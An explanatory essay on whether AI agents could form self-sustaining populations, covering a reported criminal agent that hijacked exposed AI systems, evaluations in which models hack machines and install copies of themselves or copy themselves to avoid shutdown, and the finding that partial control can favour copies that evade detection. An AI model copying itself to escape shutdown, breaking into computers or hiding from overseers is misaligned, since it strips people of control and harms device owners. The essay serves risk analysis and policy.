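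An AI agent can use stolen computing instead of paying for its own. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI system for attackers and recorded an agent that it called Skynet. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that criminals had built the agent to take over other people's exposed AI systems, steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and the victims paid for the computing. Symantec thought the design would let each break-in fund the next. But people wrote and launched the agent, and Symantec did not say how many systems the agent had captured, so the case does not show that a population of agents can support itself.

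### Copying without evolution

Most computer viruses copy themselves exactly, so they do not evolve. If a software company closes the security hole that a virus uses, there is no slightly different copy that can keep spreading. New versions appear when a programmer writes them.

AI agents could copy themselves just as exactly, but they could also pass on what they had learned. If an agent kept notes on its failed attempts and gave them to its copies, different lineages would inherit different notes, and the lineages with the most useful notes could spread fastest. Changing the weights would be harder, because training a model takes much more memory and computation than running it. Evolution outside human control would therefore probably begin with changes to prompts, notes and tools, as it has in most of the laboratory systems.

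*A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, by alexwasburne, argues that an AI replicator's form matters less than its range of abilities. Older computer viruses followed fixed instructions, whereas an AI model can read unfamiliar code, write new code and tailor a message to one victim. If people closed one security hole, an agent could look for another, even if it passed nothing new to its copies. It could therefore be harder to remove than a virus even before it had evolved.

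Alexwasburne also applies a rule from the ecologist David Tilman to AI. When species compete for the same scarce resource, the one that can keep reproducing on the least of it wins. He predicts from this that small, specialized models will win customers because they cost less to run. If agents outside human control competed for hijacked computers, the same rule would favour small models that ran on cheap machines, as long as they were still capable enough to spread.

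### When a population grows

Let R be the average number of lasting copies that each copy leaves, where a lasting copy is one that runs long enough to make its own attempts at copying. If each copy makes n attempts and each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

R = n × p

and a population of N copies becomes about N × R^t after t generations. It grows only if R is greater than 1. The figures below are invented and start from 100 copies.

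| Attempts per copy | Chance of success | R | Copies after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | About 1 |
| 4 | 30% | 1.2 | About 3,800 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 0 |

A rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% turns near-certain extinction into growth by a factor of 38. Removing copies sooner can reverse that growth. If an agent makes one attempt a day and lasts four days, R is 1.2 at a 30% success rate. If people find and remove each copy after two days, R falls to 0.6.

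Because R is an average, luck matters while there are few copies. If each copy makes four attempts to reproduce, each with a 30% chance of success, a line starting from one copy has about a 60% chance of dying out, even though R is above 1. The chance that ten separate lines all die out is below 1%. R also falls as a population grows, because the agents use up the easiest machines and owners start repairing their machines.

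### Tests up to 2025

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI systems built on two models with published weights, from Meta and Alibaba, could already replicate themselves. They reported that the systems could also copy themselves to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of replicas, and warned that AI might one day "form an AI species" and collude against people. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), claims to be the first test of self-replication from start to finish. Earlier evaluators had tested separate skills and found that models lacked the planning and persistence for some of them.

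Starting a working copy is only part of what a lasting population needs, so it is not the single boundary between safe and uncontrolled AI that the phrase "red line" suggests. These experiments do not show that the copies could pay for computers or survive a serious effort to remove them.

Researchers also disagree about whether models copy themselves unasked. Müller and colleagues cite the follow-up as evidence of self-replication "without explicit prompting", whereas AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says there is not yet evidence that models attempt it spontaneously. Part of the disagreement may be about what these terms mean. An agent that copies itself because its task requires it to keep running is following instructions, even though nobody told it to make a copy.

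RepliBench breaks replication into its parts. AISI tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks, using simulated banks and cloud companies where possible. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries would meet it. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the best model met it in 9 families. Models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity checks that banks use, and struggled to copy model weights out of realistically secured systems or to set up copies that would keep running.

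AISI designed the tests so that failure would be more informative than success. A model that fails at the separate tasks replication requires probably cannot replicate on its own, but it may still be unable to combine those tasks even if it passes them all. Failure does not always show inability, however, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused to finish the task.

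On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If four independent steps each had a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only 13% of the time, and a copy would need eight attempts to bring R above 1. The best models were also weaker at the later steps, so a realistic chance of completing all four would have been lower than 13%.

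### Replication by hacking

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents the task of breaking into another computer and starting a working copy of a model there. The copy could then do the same to another computer. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

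| Model running the agent | Model copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 6% to 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

At a 33% success rate, each copy would need four attempts to bring R above 1, and at 81% it would need two. But The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* notes that the computers had weak defences and that the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. If only one in 100 computers an agent tried was both vulnerable and powerful enough to run a copy, each copy would need 124 attempts even at Opus 4.6's 81% success rate, and each attempt might alert someone.

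The 81% figure is also weak evidence of how a lineage would spread, because Opus 4.6 was creating copies of Qwen models rather than of itself. Those copies would then attack at Qwen's lower success rates. In a simulator that the same researchers published, Opus produces 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit because it assumes an endless supply of targets. A real chain would also slow after the first generation if the copies were less capable than the model that started it.

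In a single run, a Qwen agent spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India as easily as between machines in one region. People trying to remove it would have needed cooperation from all four countries.

### Small models on household devices

The most recent tests concern much weaker computers. Zhou and Freeman, two Anthropic researchers, wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models may be only months from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them.

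GLM-5.2, a more capable model with published weights, completed the whole sequence. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the researchers had removed some security steps from the test. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that 15 cheap TV boxes could together run a relatively large model, though slowly.

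If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. Their forecast is an extrapolation from simplified tests, and Cybernews reports that broad autonomous spread is not imminent. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about open models because it sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, so independent tests would be valuable.

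The population would probably grow slowly, taking days to double. At three days per doubling, one infected device would become 1.8 million in about two months if nothing stopped the spread. That is the size of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked Android devices that Cybernews described in 2025. Kimwolf shows that this many poorly secured devices exist and that ordinary malware can capture them without AI. Slow growth would give people time to respond, but the network would have no central point where they could shut it down.

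### Forecasts and false alarms

In September 2026, Dario Amodei predicted that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet "with a persistent botnet" (a lasting network of hijacked computers). IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

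Sceptics quoted by Gulf News think that such warnings misread the Hugging Face attack. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that OpenAI had been extremely lax in isolating them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence. Their criticism concerns why the agents attacked and who was to blame, but it is less reassuring about replication, because agents would spread through any computers with lax security, whatever their motives.

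The period covered by Amodei's forecast has not yet ended. When computer failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligent AI was responsible. Investigators traced failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK. Officials and the companies reported no evidence that malicious AI was involved.

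### Proposed controls on copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control needs to be "absolute and complete". Control doesn't have to be perfect to drive a small population extinct, as smallpox vaccination showed. But a high standard makes more sense before anything has escaped, when one failure could start a population that people would have to find and remove.

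Rana and Singh offer regulators a more practical question. Instead of asking how capable a model is, they want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their example is Continual Harness, an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Such an agent is learning, but if somebody copied it at different times, the copies would differ and would pass those differences on.

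They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, covering changes to prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Developers could release a system only if it met certain conditions:

- It cannot obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant carries a digital signature that its developer can revoke.
- It runs in an isolated environment, with independent logs of its riskiest actions.
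- It passes shutdown tests set in advance, including tests in unfamiliar conditions.

Signatures are a good choice because they limit heritable variation. A computer that ran only signed variants would not run a copy that had altered itself, so agents could keep copying themselves without evolving. But this works only if the computer checks signatures, and an agent that had hijacked a TV box would bypass the check.

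Although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, their conditions are mostly yes-or-no rules and do not specify how much ability to replicate is too much. An estimate of R under realistic defences could provide such a threshold. A regulator might, for example, forbid the release of any system whose estimated R came close to 1. The estimate would be uncertain because it would depend on how many vulnerable computers existed and how quickly people removed copies, both of which change after release.

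### Published weights

These rules suit a company that runs its model on its own servers. They are much harder to apply to published weights, because anyone who downloads a model can change it without keeping records or asking for a signature. AISI says that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. In 2025, it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. A rule that applied only to closed models might therefore delay a dangerous ability by less than a year.

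Governments could ban the publication of the weights of more capable models, which would somewhat disadvantage researchers and small companies, but they could not recall the copies that people already have. Complete central control of models such as GLM-5.2 is therefore no longer possible. Even so, no self-sustaining population of AI systems is known to have arisen so far, which suggests that the other requirements still matter.

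Those requirements are easier to control. Cloud companies can check who is renting their computers, manufacturers can secure household devices, and network operators can look for hijacked machines. Anthropic's researchers recommend making systems harder to infect and also preparing for a world in which AI replicators "are here to stay".

### Would partial control favour evasion?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect control selects for AI systems that evade it. This applies only if copies differ in how well they evade control and pass those differences on to their own copies. Even then, partial control can be useful.

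Suppose that an ordinary agent has an R of 1.6 and that a variant spends so much effort on hiding that its R is only 1.1. Without any controls, the ordinary agent multiplies about 12,000-fold in 20 generations and the hidden one less than sevenfold, so hiding is a disadvantage. Now suppose that people find and delete half of the ordinary agent's copies but none of the hidden variant's. The ordinary agent's R falls to 0.8, so it dies out and only the hidden variant remains. The deletions have selected for evasion, but they have also left a population that grows much more slowly than the ordinary agent would have without controls.

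The result also depends on the kind of control. Deleting the copies that people notice gives an advantage to copies that are hard to notice. Securing vulnerable devices gives every variant fewer opportunities to spread, however well it hides. If securing devices halved both values of R again, to 0.4 and 0.55, neither variant could sustain its population unless it found another way to spread.
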